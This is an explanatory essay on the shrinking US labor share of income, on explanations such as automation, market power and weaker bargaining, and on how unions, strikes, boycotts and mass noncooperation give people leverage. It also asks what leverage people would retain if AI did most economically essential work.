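Labor's share falls whenever output per hour grows faster than hourly pay adjusted for the prices of what businesses sell. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose 4.5% and those prices rose 4.1%, so an hour's pay could buy about 0.4% more of what businesses produced. Output per hour rose 2.1%, so labor's share fell from about 53.9% to 53.0%, even though hourly pay rose 1% faster than consumer prices.

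### A record low that depends on the measure

The Bureau of Labor Statistics initially put labor's share of income at 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The government then revised its data back to 2021, and the revised index in the bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) implies that the second-quarter share was about 53.4%. The share then fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, another record low. The bureau will revise the third-quarter figure on December 8.

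Labor's share of U.S. income was much higher for most of the twentieth century than it is now. It peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a speech that the long decline began in 2001 (EconoTimes, 2026, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*).

The two most recent declines in labor's share had different causes. In the second quarter of 2026, the prices businesses received rose at an annual rate of 7%, while hourly pay rose at 4%. In the third quarter, output per hour grew unusually fast. Only the third-quarter pattern resembles what would happen if machines were replacing workers, and productivity figures for a single quarter are unreliable.

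Labor's share is lower when measured as employees' pay divided by gross domestic income (all the income earned in the economy), which was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 will likely be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees get less than half. The pay figure includes government employees but nothing for the work of the self-employed.

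The economist Joel Prakken argues in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) that the official series has a flaw that higher import duties have made more important. If businesses pay workers $60 and owners $40, labor's share is 60%. If new duties then add $5 to prices and the government collects it, the official method divides $60 by $105 and gets 57%, even though workers and owners receive the same amounts as before. After removing such taxes, Prakken found that labor's share fell from about 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022 and then stopped falling. His data end in the first quarter of 2026, and the official share has since fallen another percentage point.

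Labor's share of income has not fallen in other rich countries as it has in the United States. Autor and Kausik calculate that it fell by an average of 0.1% a year in the United States between 1954 and 2019, but rose by an average of 0.06% a year in eleven other industrialized countries between 1995 and 2021. The economists Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton reached a similar conclusion in 2020, after treating housing and self-employment the same way in every country. European and Japanese firms could buy much the same machines as American ones, so technology alone is unlikely to explain the American decline.

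### Jobs so far

Labor's share of income can fall without mass joblessness. US unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). In February, Barr had seen little evidence that AI was driving up unemployment, according to investingLive's summary of his speech.

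AI may affect some groups of workers before it affects labor's total share of income. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records to track employment in jobs that AI could do, such as programming and customer service. They found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen by more than a tenth compared with less exposed jobs, while older workers in the same jobs saw no similar fall. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which could account for part of the decline.

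Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no clear effect of AI chatbots on pay or hours in eleven exposed occupations in Denmark through 2024. Both studies cover a period before AI systems could finish a day's work on their own, so they provide little evidence about what employers will do with the systems of late 2026.

### Why the share fell

Economists have proposed several explanations for the long decline in labor's share of income, including automation, imports, an aging workforce, the growing power of large firms and the weakness of unions. Only some of these would mean that employers need workers less.

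| Explanation | What happens | Do employers need workers less? |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Machines take over tasks that people did | Yes, for those tasks |
| Market power | Dominant firms raise prices or take sales from firms that spend more on wages | Not necessarily |
| Weaker bargaining | Workers win a smaller part of their employers' profits | No |
| Accounting | Taxes or assumptions about the self-employed change the figure | No |

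Market power can lower labor's share of national income even if no company changes the share it pays its workers. Suppose small firms pay 70% of their income to labor and large ones pay 50%. If each group earns half of all business income, the overall share is 60%. If the large firms grow until they earn 80%, the share drops to 54%. David Autor and four colleagues found in 2020 that a shift like this toward what they called superstar firms explained much of the decline in the American share.

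Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers argued the same year that workers' loss of power could explain the entire fall in labor's share of income. Workers in unions and at large, profitable companies used to earn more than similar workers elsewhere, and much of that advantage has disappeared. *Do Unions Shape Political Ideologies at Work?* (2022) points out that unions seem to have only limited effects at individual workplaces, which is a difficulty for explanations that give them so much importance.

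These explanations overlap, since a company that can automate a job can more easily refuse a raise. But if bargaining is the main cause, the labor share fell because workers became less able to use the leverage they had, not because the economy could run without them.

### A smaller share of a larger income

Average hourly pay equals output per hour multiplied by labor's share of income. If output is $50 an hour and the share is 60%, average pay is $30. If automation raises output to $60 and lowers the share to 54%, average pay rises to $32.40.

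Autor and Kausik estimate that labor's falling share of income accounted for about 16% of the growth in real wages in the United States between 1954 and 2019. Their argument assumes competitive markets. They would expect wages to fall if labor's share fell because powerful firms kept more for themselves.

The estimate also depends on the unit used to measure capital, because the formula includes the logarithm of the value of capital per hour worked. A 1% fall in the labor share goes with a rise of about 2.4% in American wages if capital is measured in dollars, but with a fall in wages if the same capital is measured in thousands of dollars. The 16% figure is therefore doubtful, but real pay can still rise while the labor share falls, as happened in the year to late 2026.

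### When machines can do all the essential work

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models an extreme case of the decline in labor's share of income. Computers can do every kind of valuable work, given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. He divides work into bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, and accessory work, which can stay at a fixed level as the economy grows. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while live performance and fine dining may be accessory.

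In the model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, even though comparative advantage might suggest leaving some of it to people. The number of people is limited, so an essential task that only they did would hold back everything else, and it would become worth spending computing power on that task too. People could still help with bottleneck work or do accessory work that nobody bothers to automate.

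Workers' pay would then depend on how much computing power they save. Suppose replacing a worker takes 10 units of computing power, and each unit produces $5,000 a year. The worker would then earn $50,000 a year. The invented figures below show an economy with 100 such workers.

| Units of computing power | Total output | Total wages | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 million | $5 million | 50% |
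| 9,000 | $50 million | $5 million | 10% |
| 99,000 | $500 million | $5 million | 1% |

Wages stop growing, but nobody in this example becomes poorer. Restrepo also shows that workers' total pay would be at least as high as it was before the technology existed, because otherwise some workers could earn more by moving to a zone without AI and working as they used to. This argument fails if those workers would need land or energy that the AI economy has already taken, which is the danger Mohseni raised. The result also covers only total pay, so people whose skills were once scarce could lose a great deal.

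Workers could face large swings in pay before that point. If computing power is scarce, Restrepo expects automation to be gradual and total wages to keep rising. If computing power is plentiful and inventors are still working out how to automate each job, pay could suddenly collapse in one occupation while soaring in another that nobody had yet automated. For a time, workers in the last essential jobs would have great leverage, while everyone else would have little.

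Restrepo's model also shows why the labor share is a poor measure of leverage. In a traditional model, people and machines multiply each other's output, so an economy with a labor share of 50% produces nothing if every worker leaves. In the first row of the table the share is also 50%, but if every worker left, the computers would still produce half as much as before. In the last row they would still produce 99% as much, even though workers there earn what they always did.

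### How a smaller share could weaken workers politically

A fall in labor's share could reduce workers' political influence, partly because owners would have a larger part of the country's income to spend on campaigns and lobbying. Unions, which collect small sums from many people, accounted for a quarter of spending by American political action committees in 2009. Their income depends on how many members they have and what those members earn, so it could remain steady while labor's share fell.

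Organization may matter more than money. Unions persuade members and some nonmembers to vote, and they tell legislators what their constituents want. If automation closes the workplaces where unions are strong, workers lose this help even if they find other jobs at similar pay.

Politicians may also listen to workers because a strike or a slump in production could make them lose an election. This threat weakens as machines take over production. Its strength depends on how much output workers can stop, which the labor share does not measure.

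Finally, people who contribute less to the economy may lose status, and politicians may then take their views less seriously. There is little direct evidence for this. The political scientist Nicholas Carnes found that people from working-class jobs have held fewer than 2% of the seats in Congress since at least the early twentieth century. Congress therefore had almost no members from working-class jobs even when labor's share of income was at its highest.

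### Unions and votes in Congress

The best evidence on any of these steps concerns unions. Becher and Stegmueller's *Reducing Unequal Representation* (2020) examined whether members of the US House of Representatives paid more attention to poor constituents where unions were stronger. An earlier version, *Curbing Unequal Representation* (2019), describes the design in detail.

Becher and Stegmueller used a survey that asked 223,000 people how they would vote on bills before Congress. For 27 of these votes between 2005 and 2012, they estimated what low-income and high-income people in each district wanted and compared the estimates with how each representative voted. They measured local union membership using more than 350,000 records from reports that unions must file with the Department of Labor.

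Representatives generally followed the views of richer constituents more closely than those of poorer ones. An increase of one standard deviation in union membership, a typical difference between districts, raised their responsiveness to the poor by six to eight percentage points. In districts with relatively strong unions, they responded about equally to rich and poor.

Union membership might accompany better representation without causing it. Places where neighbors trust one another may have both strong unions and attentive politicians, and politicians can also weaken unions by changing the law. Becher and Stegmueller therefore used the location of mines in the 1950s. Unions had organized nearly all coal and metal mines by then, and later spread from them to other local industries. Mine locations depended on geology, so differences in membership that trace back to mining are less likely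 to result from recent politics. Using these differences, they still found better representation where union membership was higher.

This method works only if no other lasting feature of old mining districts affects how their representatives vote. Mining may have left behind poverty or a tradition of class politics, either of which could affect those votes even where the unions have gone. The researchers controlled for many local differences, but statistical controls cannot rule out every such legacy. Researchers are also still studying how to measure local membership. *How Low Can You Go?* (2026), for example, tests administrative union records against other evidence.

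Unions had influence partly through campaign contributions and partly by affecting which party won the seat. A separate study by James Feigenbaum, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Vanessa Williamson is consistent with this. They compared neighboring counties on either side of state borders and found that right-to-work laws, which stop unions from requiring payments from the workers they represent, cut the Democratic share of the presidential vote by about 3.5 percentage points and lowered turnout.

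A country with strong unions can still have unequal political influence. About half of Norwegian employees belong to a union, yet Ruben Mathisen found in *Affluence and Influence in a Social Democracy* (2023) that Norwegian policy also followed the affluent more closely than the poor. Gilens and Page found that mass-membership groups had less effect on US national policy than business groups did. Unions may change how a local representative votes but not which bills reach a vote.

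### Whether the labor share itself matters

These studies show that legislators give organized workers more attention, but none tests whether governments listen less to workers when labor's share of national income is smaller. A district can have strong unions and a low labor share, for example if its main employer is a highly automated factory whose remaining workers are nearly all union members.

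The dates also count against a simple link. Gilens and Page's policy data cover 1981 to 2002, almost entirely before the long decline in the American labor share began. That decline can't have started any advantage affluent Americans had in those years, though it might have increased it since.

A comparison of labor's share with government responsiveness over time would be hard to interpret because union membership, trade, campaign spending and the parties' positions all changed over the same decades. Causation could also run the other way, since a government that already favored owners might reduce labor's share by weakening unions or letting dominant firms merge. In comparisons between countries, the figures for labor's share also depend on how each country counts the self-employed.

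Local shocks would allow a better test. Robots and imports have hit some districts much harder than others, and in some of the harder-hit districts the remaining workers stayed organized. If representatives there kept following workers' views as labor's share fell, workers' influence would come mainly from organization. If they stopped, even well-organized workers' influence would have depended on employers needing them.

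## Strikes, boycotts and mass noncooperation

Unions can influence legislators with donations and votes, but their oldest tactic is the strike. A strike is one form of noncooperation, the organized refusal to work, buy, pay, obey or serve. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), the American political scientist Gene Sharp explained how such refusals can defeat rulers who have far more money and weapons than their opponents. A dictator depends on thousands of people to collect taxes, drive trains and guard prisons. They do this out of habit, fear, self-interest or a sense of duty, and he loses power if they stop. Sharp listed 198 ways of resisting without violence, from mock funerals to general strikes.

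The theory works less well when a ruler doesn't need the people he mistreats. An occupying army that wants a region's land but not its labor loses little if the inhabitants stop working. The sociologist Johan Galtung argued that people in this position need allies whom the ruler does depend on, such as his own citizens, to withhold cooperation on their behalf.

### From a grievance to a refusal that works

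Most people who hate their government or employer do nothing about it, because anyone who refuses alone risks punishment and changes nothing. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that whether a protest spreads can depend on one person. Suppose one of 100 workers will walk out whatever the others do, a second will join once one person is out, a third once two are out, and so on. All 100 end up on strike. If the second worker instead waits for two others, the strike stops at one person, although the workforce is almost exactly as angry as in the first case. The economist Timur Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why communist governments in Eastern Europe looked stable until shortly before they fell. He argued that people had hidden their opinions, so nobody knew how many others would join a revolt.

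Once people have walked out, they have to stay united when an employer offers some of them a separate deal or the police try to provoke them. They also have to hold out long enough for the other side to lose more than it would by giving in. In the invented example below, the workers' demands would cost their employer $10 million. Each worker normally earns $1,000 a week and has $2,800 in savings.

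| Weekly strike pay | Weeks workers can last | Employer's weekly loss | Employer's total loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 4 | $2 million | $8 million | Employer waits |
| $600 | 7 | $2 million | $14 million | Employer settles |
| $600 | 7 | $0.5 million, with replacement workers | $3.5 million | Employer waits |

Strikers can therefore gain leverage without becoming more useful to their employer. In June 2025 Oregon's governor signed a law that gives strikers unemployment pay, which only three other states offered, according to Fortune. Elsewhere a strike can be very expensive for strikers. The staff of the Writers Guild of America, a union for screenwriters, went on strike against the guild in 2026, and their own union said that strikers had lost their health insurance, according to NPR's *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (2026).

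### Counting successes and failures

Until the 2000s, the evidence for Sharp's theory consisted mostly of famous victories. Erica Chenoweth, then a doctoral student working on terrorism, heard about these at a workshop in 2006 and kept thinking of defeats such as Tiananmen Square. Another attendee, Maria Stephan, challenged Chenoweth to design a proper test, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025). Chenoweth and Stephan collected data on 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, each with at least 1,000 participants, that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede.

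In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Chenoweth and Stephan reported that more than half of the nonviolent campaigns they studied had succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its whole aim within a year of its peak. By this standard, Indian independence was only a partial success, because the British took too long to leave. They excluded the American civil rights movement because it wanted reform. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) found much the same success rates in a larger set of 565 campaigns that had ended by 2019.

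| Type of campaign | Succeeded | Partly succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent | 51% | 16% | 33% |
| Violent | 26% | 12% | 61% |

Chenoweth's explanation is that many more people will join a march or a strike than an armed band. The government needs the support of soldiers, officials and business owners, and a large, varied movement is more likely to include their friends and relatives.

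The "3.5% rule" comes from the same research. Chenoweth noticed that no government in the data had survived once 3.5% of its population took part in a campaign's peak event, and presented the figure in a 2013 talk. Activists have since treated 3.5% as a target, which in the United States would mean nearly 12 million people. But Chenoweth (2024) reports in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* that a movement in Bahrain failed after more than 6% of the population joined it, and that most successful movements never reached 3.5%. Harvard Magazine lists Brunei as a second exception.

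People also join more readily when a ruler already seems likely to fall, so a campaign's huge crowds may be partly a result of its approaching success. Because these campaigns aimed to remove governments or win independence, activists can learn little from the figure about how many people it takes to change a policy in a democracy.

### Why uprisings fail more often now

Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 65% of the time in the 1990s but less than 34% of the time between 2010 and 2019, when violent campaigns succeeded 8% of the time. In 2020 Chenoweth attributed the decline in nonviolent success mainly to changes in the movements. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Organizers can now use social media to gather a crowd within days, so they rely on marches, which disrupt an economy much less than a general strike. More than half of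 nonviolent movements also had a violent fringe, up from about a third, which gave governments an excuse for repression.

By 2025 Chenoweth was putting more weight on governments' success in keeping their security forces loyal, according to Harvard Magazine. Young protesters helped bring down governments in Nepal and Madagascar in 2025, but in Tanzania a crackdown killed more than a thousand people. Chenoweth and Cebul point out in *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (2026) that leaderless movements form quickly and are hard to suppress, but struggle to restrain their members or make promises in negotiations.

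*Only a Moment in Time?* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the idea that better organization would restore the old success rate. It used a different dataset to examine whether autocracies became democratic during or within two years of a mass campaign for democracy. It found that such campaigns made democracy more likely from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, but found no reliable effect before or after. About ten of the campaigns that failed since 2010 would have had to succeed to remove most of the recent decline. The rise and fall in the campaigns' effect did not match changes in where they took place, what the movements were like or how much repression they faced.

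These dates don't fit the simplest form of Sharp's theory well. Dictators needed workers and officials in 1960, 1995 and 2019, so their need for people can't explain why uprisings led to democracy mainly in the years between 1960 and 2019. Foreign governments may be part of the explanation. The Soviet Union stopped propping up its allies in the late 1980s, and for some time afterwards rulers who relied on Western aid had a reason not to shoot at crowds. The political scientist Daniel Ritter argues that this dependence made them vulnerable. Chenoweth doubts that democratic patrons had so much control over their allies, or used it so consistently.

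### Objections to the success rates

The advantage of nonviolence is in dispute. Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalyzed the 2011 book in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* and concluded that it had misreported some results and that others disappeared after modest changes to the statistical models. They found no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective, though they stress that they have not shown nonviolence to backfire.

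Part of the problem is deciding what to count. The political scientist Alexei Anisin objected that the dataset left out failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent ones, and that it ignored unarmed violence, such as throwing stones and burning cars. Dahl and colleagues note that moving even a few campaigns from one category to the other can change the conclusions. The dataset also requires at least 1,000 participants, which excludes movements that a government crushed before they could grow. If people take up arms mainly where peaceful protest looks hopeless, violent campaigns face stronger opponents from the start.

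The one-year limit could make nonviolence look less effective than it is. The Polish trade union Solidarity won a partly free election seven years after the government banned it in 1982. *Mass Mobilization and Incumbent-led Regime Changes* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) links nonviolent movements to liberalizing reforms by rulers who stayed in office, which a count of fallen governments would miss. Dahl and colleagues also found no sign that violent campaigns bring democracy, whichever dataset they used. So the evidence against armed revolt as a route to democracy is stronger than the evidence that peaceful revolt usually works.

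### Whether it matters who protests

If noncooperation works because rulers need the people who refuse, movements whose members can stop the economy should do best. *Who Revolts?* (Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig, 2019) recorded which social groups dominated opposition movements around the world from 1900 to 2006. Movements of industrial workers were the most likely to lead to democracy, and this result survived many checks. The evidence for the urban middle class was mixed. *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig, 2019), the researchers' own summary, adds that peasant-led protests rarely brought democratic reform.

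Peasants are needed too, because they grow the food, so being needed can't be the whole explanation. Factory workers are easier to organize because they work side by side, and Dahlum and colleagues emphasize the workers' unions, foreign labor contacts and political parties. The study can't separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of being able to halt production. Industrial countries may also be more likely to become democratic for other reasons, although the study controlled for some of these.

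Economic structure also seems to affect whether people try noncooperation. Butcher and Svensson (2016), in *Manufacturing Dissent*, found that nonviolent campaigns were more likely to begin in countries where manufacturing made up more of the economy. They argue that organized labor connects many people the state depends on. Pinckney (2020), in *Curving the resource curse*, found that nonviolent campaigns were less likely to begin in autocracies with large oil and gas revenues.

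Butcher and Svensson measured manufacturing's share of output, not of jobs. Between 1960 and 2006 the two usually went together, but an automated factory adds to output while employing hardly anyone. If their explanation is right, a country full of such factories would have fewer uprisings than we would expect from its manufacturing output.

### A strike at Boeing and a strike in the control towers

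In September 2024 about 33,000 machinists at the aircraft maker Boeing rejected a 25% pay rise and walked out. Fortune's *Strikes* pages reported that the strike halted manufacturing across the company's Seattle hub. Boeing could not quickly train other people to build airliners, and airlines pay much of a plane's price only on delivery, so that money stopped coming in. The strikers lost their company health insurance, and the union paid them only $250 a week, starting in the third week. After 53 days they accepted a rise of 38% over four years. Boeing refused to bring back the traditional pension that many of them wanted, so even workers who could stop nearly all production had to compromise.

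Nearly 13,000 American air traffic controllers, who also seemed indispensable, struck in August 1981. Federal law banned strikes by government employees. President Reagan gave the controllers 48 hours to return, then dismissed more than 11,000 who stayed out. The government had already planned to reduce traffic at busy airports, and it staffed the towers with supervisors, military controllers and controllers who had not struck. Airlines were soon running well over half their normal flights. In October the union lost its right to represent controllers, and the government took years to rebuild the workforce.

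Air travel needed controllers as much as Boeing needed machinists, but the government could accept a poorer service until it had trained new controllers. AI could weaken striking workers in the same way, even if it did their work less well, as long as it did it well enough for the employer to outlast the strike.

### Strikes over AI

Hollywood's screenwriters bargained over AI before it could do much of their work. About 11,500 of them went on strike in May 2023, partly to limit the use of AI, and stalled film and television production for nearly five months, according to LPM (2023). Studios could keep filming scripts they already had until the actors also went on strike in July. In October, 99% of the writers who voted approved a new contract.

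WGAE's *Artificial Intelligence* sets out the contract's terms on AI. AI does not count as a writer, so a studio can't give a writer an AI-written script and pay only the lower rewrite fee. Studios can't require writers to use AI, and must tell them if any material they receive came from AI. But the contract does not stop studios from using AI, and it leaves open whether they can train AI on writers' scripts.

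The guild and the studios agreed on the next contract without a strike. WGA (2026) reports that 90% of voting members approved it in April 2026, and that it should bring $280 million in new funding for their health plan. The studios kept the 2023 rules on AI and agreed to notify the guild in writing if they license writers' work for AI training, according to Screen Daily. The guild can then ask to discuss payment, which is much less than a right to refuse the licensing. The guild was negotiating in a shrinking industry.

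Video game performers struck for nearly a year over AI copies of their voices and movements. In July 2025 they approved a contract that requires their consent for such copies and lets them suspend that consent during a strike. Otherwise, an employer could use a performer's voice to break a strike the performer had joined. OnLabor argues that international labor standards should forbid AI strikebreaking more generally. A committee of the International Labour Organization holds that hiring outsiders to replace strikers for an indefinite period endangers the right to strike, but it has not yet considered a case involving AI.

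Journalists have less power to disrupt. On April 8, 2026, about 150 employees of the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica struck for 24 hours after more than two years of negotiations, according to thehuman2ai's *Poynter* (2026). Their demands included a ban on layoffs caused by AI. An investigative newsroom can lose a day's work without losing much income, so the strike put pressure on management mainly through publicity.

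People who have already lost their jobs to AI can't strike. In The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?*, Paolo Natali argues that AI removes jobs before the workers who hold them see themselves as a group, and that programmers and other office workers were never keen to join unions. The Hollywood contracts suggest that workers should bargain early. But these contracts expire, and the studios may need writers less when the current writers' contract ends in 2030.

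### How boycotts work

Customers can refuse too, but a boycott needs many of them, and each loses something by taking part. In December 1955 Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, who made up about three-quarters of the city's bus passengers, stopped riding its segregated buses. They organized car pools and stayed off for 381 days. The bus company lost most of its income, but it did not have the power to grant what the boycotters wanted, because segregation was the law and city officials would not give way. Segregation on the buses ended after the Supreme Court upheld a ruling against it in a separate lawsuit.

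Most boycotts do far less damage to sales. After the head of the food company Goya praised President Trump in 2020, Trump's opponents called for a boycott and his supporters urged people to buy more. Jura Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu found that Goya's sales rose by 22%, then returned to normal within three weeks. In 2023, conservatives boycotted Bud Light over a promotion with a transgender influencer. The same researchers found that this boycott cut the brand's sales by more than a quarter for at least three months. Beer drinkers could easily switch to a similar brand, and many of Bud Light's customers were conservatives.

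A boycott can also work by damaging a company's reputation. The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies from 1990 to 2005 and found that companies were more likely to make concessions when a boycott attracted more media attention, especially if their reputations were already declining. Such studies usually cover boycotts that newspapers reported, so they probably make boycotts look more effective than they are.

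### What people could still refuse if machines did the work

People without jobs can still march in the street, and they have more time for it. But protests usually influence a government by persuading others, such as soldiers, officials or business owners, to stop cooperating with it. If machines took over those roles too, protesters could no longer find the allies that Galtung thought unneeded people must rely on. In a democracy, they could still persuade voters.

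People could also refuse to buy goods or to pay rent and debts. This would hurt companies that sell to the public, but not those that sell mainly to governments or to other automated companies.

An automated economy would still need land, electricity and water. Owners could refuse to sell land for data centers, residents could oppose permits or sue, and the few remaining technicians could strike where the law allowed it. Their leverage would depend on the government's willingness to obey courts and planning boards. It would also shrink if companies could build elsewhere or pay the technicians enough to stay at work. As in Mohseni's model, a delay that costs a fixed amount matters less as the economy grows.

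AI might make refusal easier to organize. If each person had a loyal AI representative, the representatives could privately find out who else would join a strike or boycott, and start it only when enough people had agreed. This would solve the problem in Granovetter's example. Kulveit argues in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that such representatives would help a little but not enough, because companies and governments would have AI too, and could afford more powerful versions. Today a company's thinking is limited by the people it employs, so one clever opponent can sometimes outwit it, but a cheap personal AI would probably lose to an expensive corporate one.

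Kulveit adds that even if every AI were equally capable, a company's AIs could share information and pursue a single goal, while the AIs of millions of citizens would have to reconcile different aims. He concludes that people also need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens. One reader replied that AI representatives with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do. Another proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI and have these AIs debate in a parliament with fixed rules. That would require a government already willing to share power. Neither idea would restore the leverage of people whose work nobody needed, since even a perfectly organized strike by them would not harm their opponents.

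## Consumers, owners and what markets produce

Companies that no longer needed people as workers might still need them as customers, since a firm that sells to the public has to make things people will buy. But markets respond to people's money rather than their needs, and most people get their money by working, so any protection people get from their spending may still depend on their work.

The history of eflornithine, a drug for sleeping sickness, shows the difference between needing a product and being able to pay for it. Its manufacturer stopped making it in the 1990s because the patients, mostly poor villagers in Africa, could not pay for it. In 2000, US regulators approved a cream with the same ingredient for slowing the growth of women's facial hair, a product with plenty of paying customers. In 2001, the manufacturer agreed to supply the sleeping sickness drug free, under public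 pressure from a campaign led by Doctors Without Borders.

In the United States, wages and benefits from employers make up about three-fifths of personal income. Government payments make up nearly a fifth, and taxes on wages fund much of them. Children live on their parents' earnings, and many retired people live on what they saved from their own.

### From lost wages to a different mix of goods

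US consumer spending is about 70% of the country's output, and Kulveit and colleagues take this as a sign that the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. If AI did the work, money would no longer go mainly to workers, and households would have less to spend unless governments redistributed far more than they do now. Firms would then make less of what households buy and more of what the remaining buyers wanted, such as computing power for other firms, even if nobody had decided that people mattered less.

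Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or get richer, but their share of all spending shrinks until they have little influence over what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. The invented figures below show how prices can determine which outcome occurs.

| | Today | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
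|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People's spending | 70 | 140 | 70 |
| People's share | 70% | 14% | 7% |
| Price of essentials | 1 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Essentials that people could buy | 70 | 93 | 18 |

In the last column, people have as much money as before, but AI companies have bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues add that supply chains for goods humans use could close once too few people could afford those goods. Other things, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, might be very cheap.

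Markets have priced people out of food before. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), Amartya Sen argued that Bengal had only about 5% less food in 1943 than its average over the previous five years. Wartime spending in Calcutta pushed up the price of rice, and farm laborers' wages did not keep pace. Some economists think the harvest was much worse than Sen estimated, but few dispute that the people who starved were mainly those whose earnings no longer bought enough rice.

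### Whether firms would hold back to keep their customers

In 1914 Henry Ford roughly doubled his workers' pay to $5 a day, in part because they kept quitting. That was a more pressing reason than the popular explanation, that he wanted them to be able to buy his cars. Ford had about 14,000 workers and sold more than 200,000 cars a year, so even if every worker had bought a new car annually, they would have accounted for less than 7% of his sales.

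Employers as a group depend on their workers as customers, though no single employer depends much on its own staff. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models what happens when firms know this. In the model, each firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings, while the loss of that worker's spending is spread across all the firms in the market.

Suppose two firms share a market. Each pays $5 million a year in wages for work that AI could do for $3 million. If either firm replaces its staff, the replaced workers spend $3 million less on the two firms' products, and each firm loses half of that. The table shows how one firm's yearly profit changes.

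| | The other firm keeps its staff | The other firm replaces its staff |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its staff | No change | Falls by $1.5 million |
| This firm replaces its staff | Rises by $0.5 million | Falls by $1 million |

Each firm earns $0.5 million more by replacing its staff, whatever the other firm does. But if both do so, each ends up $1 million worse off than if neither had. Foreseeing this doesn't help, because a firm that keeps its staff still loses sales when the other lays off workers. The firms could promise each other to hold back, but each would gain by breaking the promise unless somebody could enforce it. When the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

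Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider a less extreme case, in which each further job is harder to automate. In one of their examples, seven firms share a market. If the wage is $100,000, AI does a job for $30,000 and saves the firm $70,000 before setup costs. The setup cost for a job starts at zero and rises by $1,000 for each percent of the staff already replaced. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay elsewhere, and workers spend half their income in this market, so each lost job costs the seven firms $35,000 in sales. The firm that cut the job bears only $5,000 of this.

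Each firm therefore keeps automating until it has replaced 65% of its staff, although the firms' combined profit would be highest at 35%. For every 100 original jobs, replacing 65% adds about $160,000 to a firm's profit and reduces workers' income from $10 million to $5.45 million. If every firm stopped at 35%, automation would add about $610,000 to profit and workers' income would fall to $7.55 million.

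More competition makes the problem worse, since each firm then bears less of the loss. A monopolist would automate 35% of jobs. If four of the seven firms acted together, they would automate 50%, and the other three would still automate 65%. Lower wages would make automation less attractive but would also leave workers with less to spend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated job, $30,000 in this example, would bring the firms down to 35%. A universal basic income would raise sales without changing what a firm gains from cutting one more job.

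The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the market, which exaggerates the loss. With the sample values, and leaving setup costs aside, total sales would stop falling if owners' spending in the market equalled half of what they saved. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that owners' spending narrows the gap between what firms do and what would suit them jointly, but does not close it. They also acknowledge that layoffs have not yet been large or fast enough to produce the sign they would look for, falling profits alongside mass layoffs.

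Another reason to doubt that firms' need for customers would protect workers is that, in the model, firms have less reason to keep workers on as customers when AI is cheaper. Replacing workers can hurt firms as a group, as in the two-firm example, only if each lost job reduces their sales by more than it saves in wages. As AI gets cheaper, the saving approaches the whole wage, which is the most a worker can spend in the market. If AI cost nothing in the seven-firm example, firms acting together would still replace 65% of their staff, and competing firms would replace 95%.

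### Whether an economy needs mass consumers

If firms did cut most of their staff, somebody would still have to buy what they made. In 1905 the Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky argued that the buyers need not be the public. He imagined an economy in which machines had replaced every worker but one, and claimed that it could keep growing as long as owners used their profits to buy more machines. Many of his fellow Marxists found this absurd. The Polish economist Michał Kalecki later argued that such an economy was possible, but that nothing guaranteed owners would invest enough to keep it going.

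China's economy grew quickly for decades while household spending was only about two-fifths of output, far below the American share. Investment and exports made up much of the rest. That growth still required hundreds of millions of workers, so it shows only that production can expand rapidly without most of it going to households.

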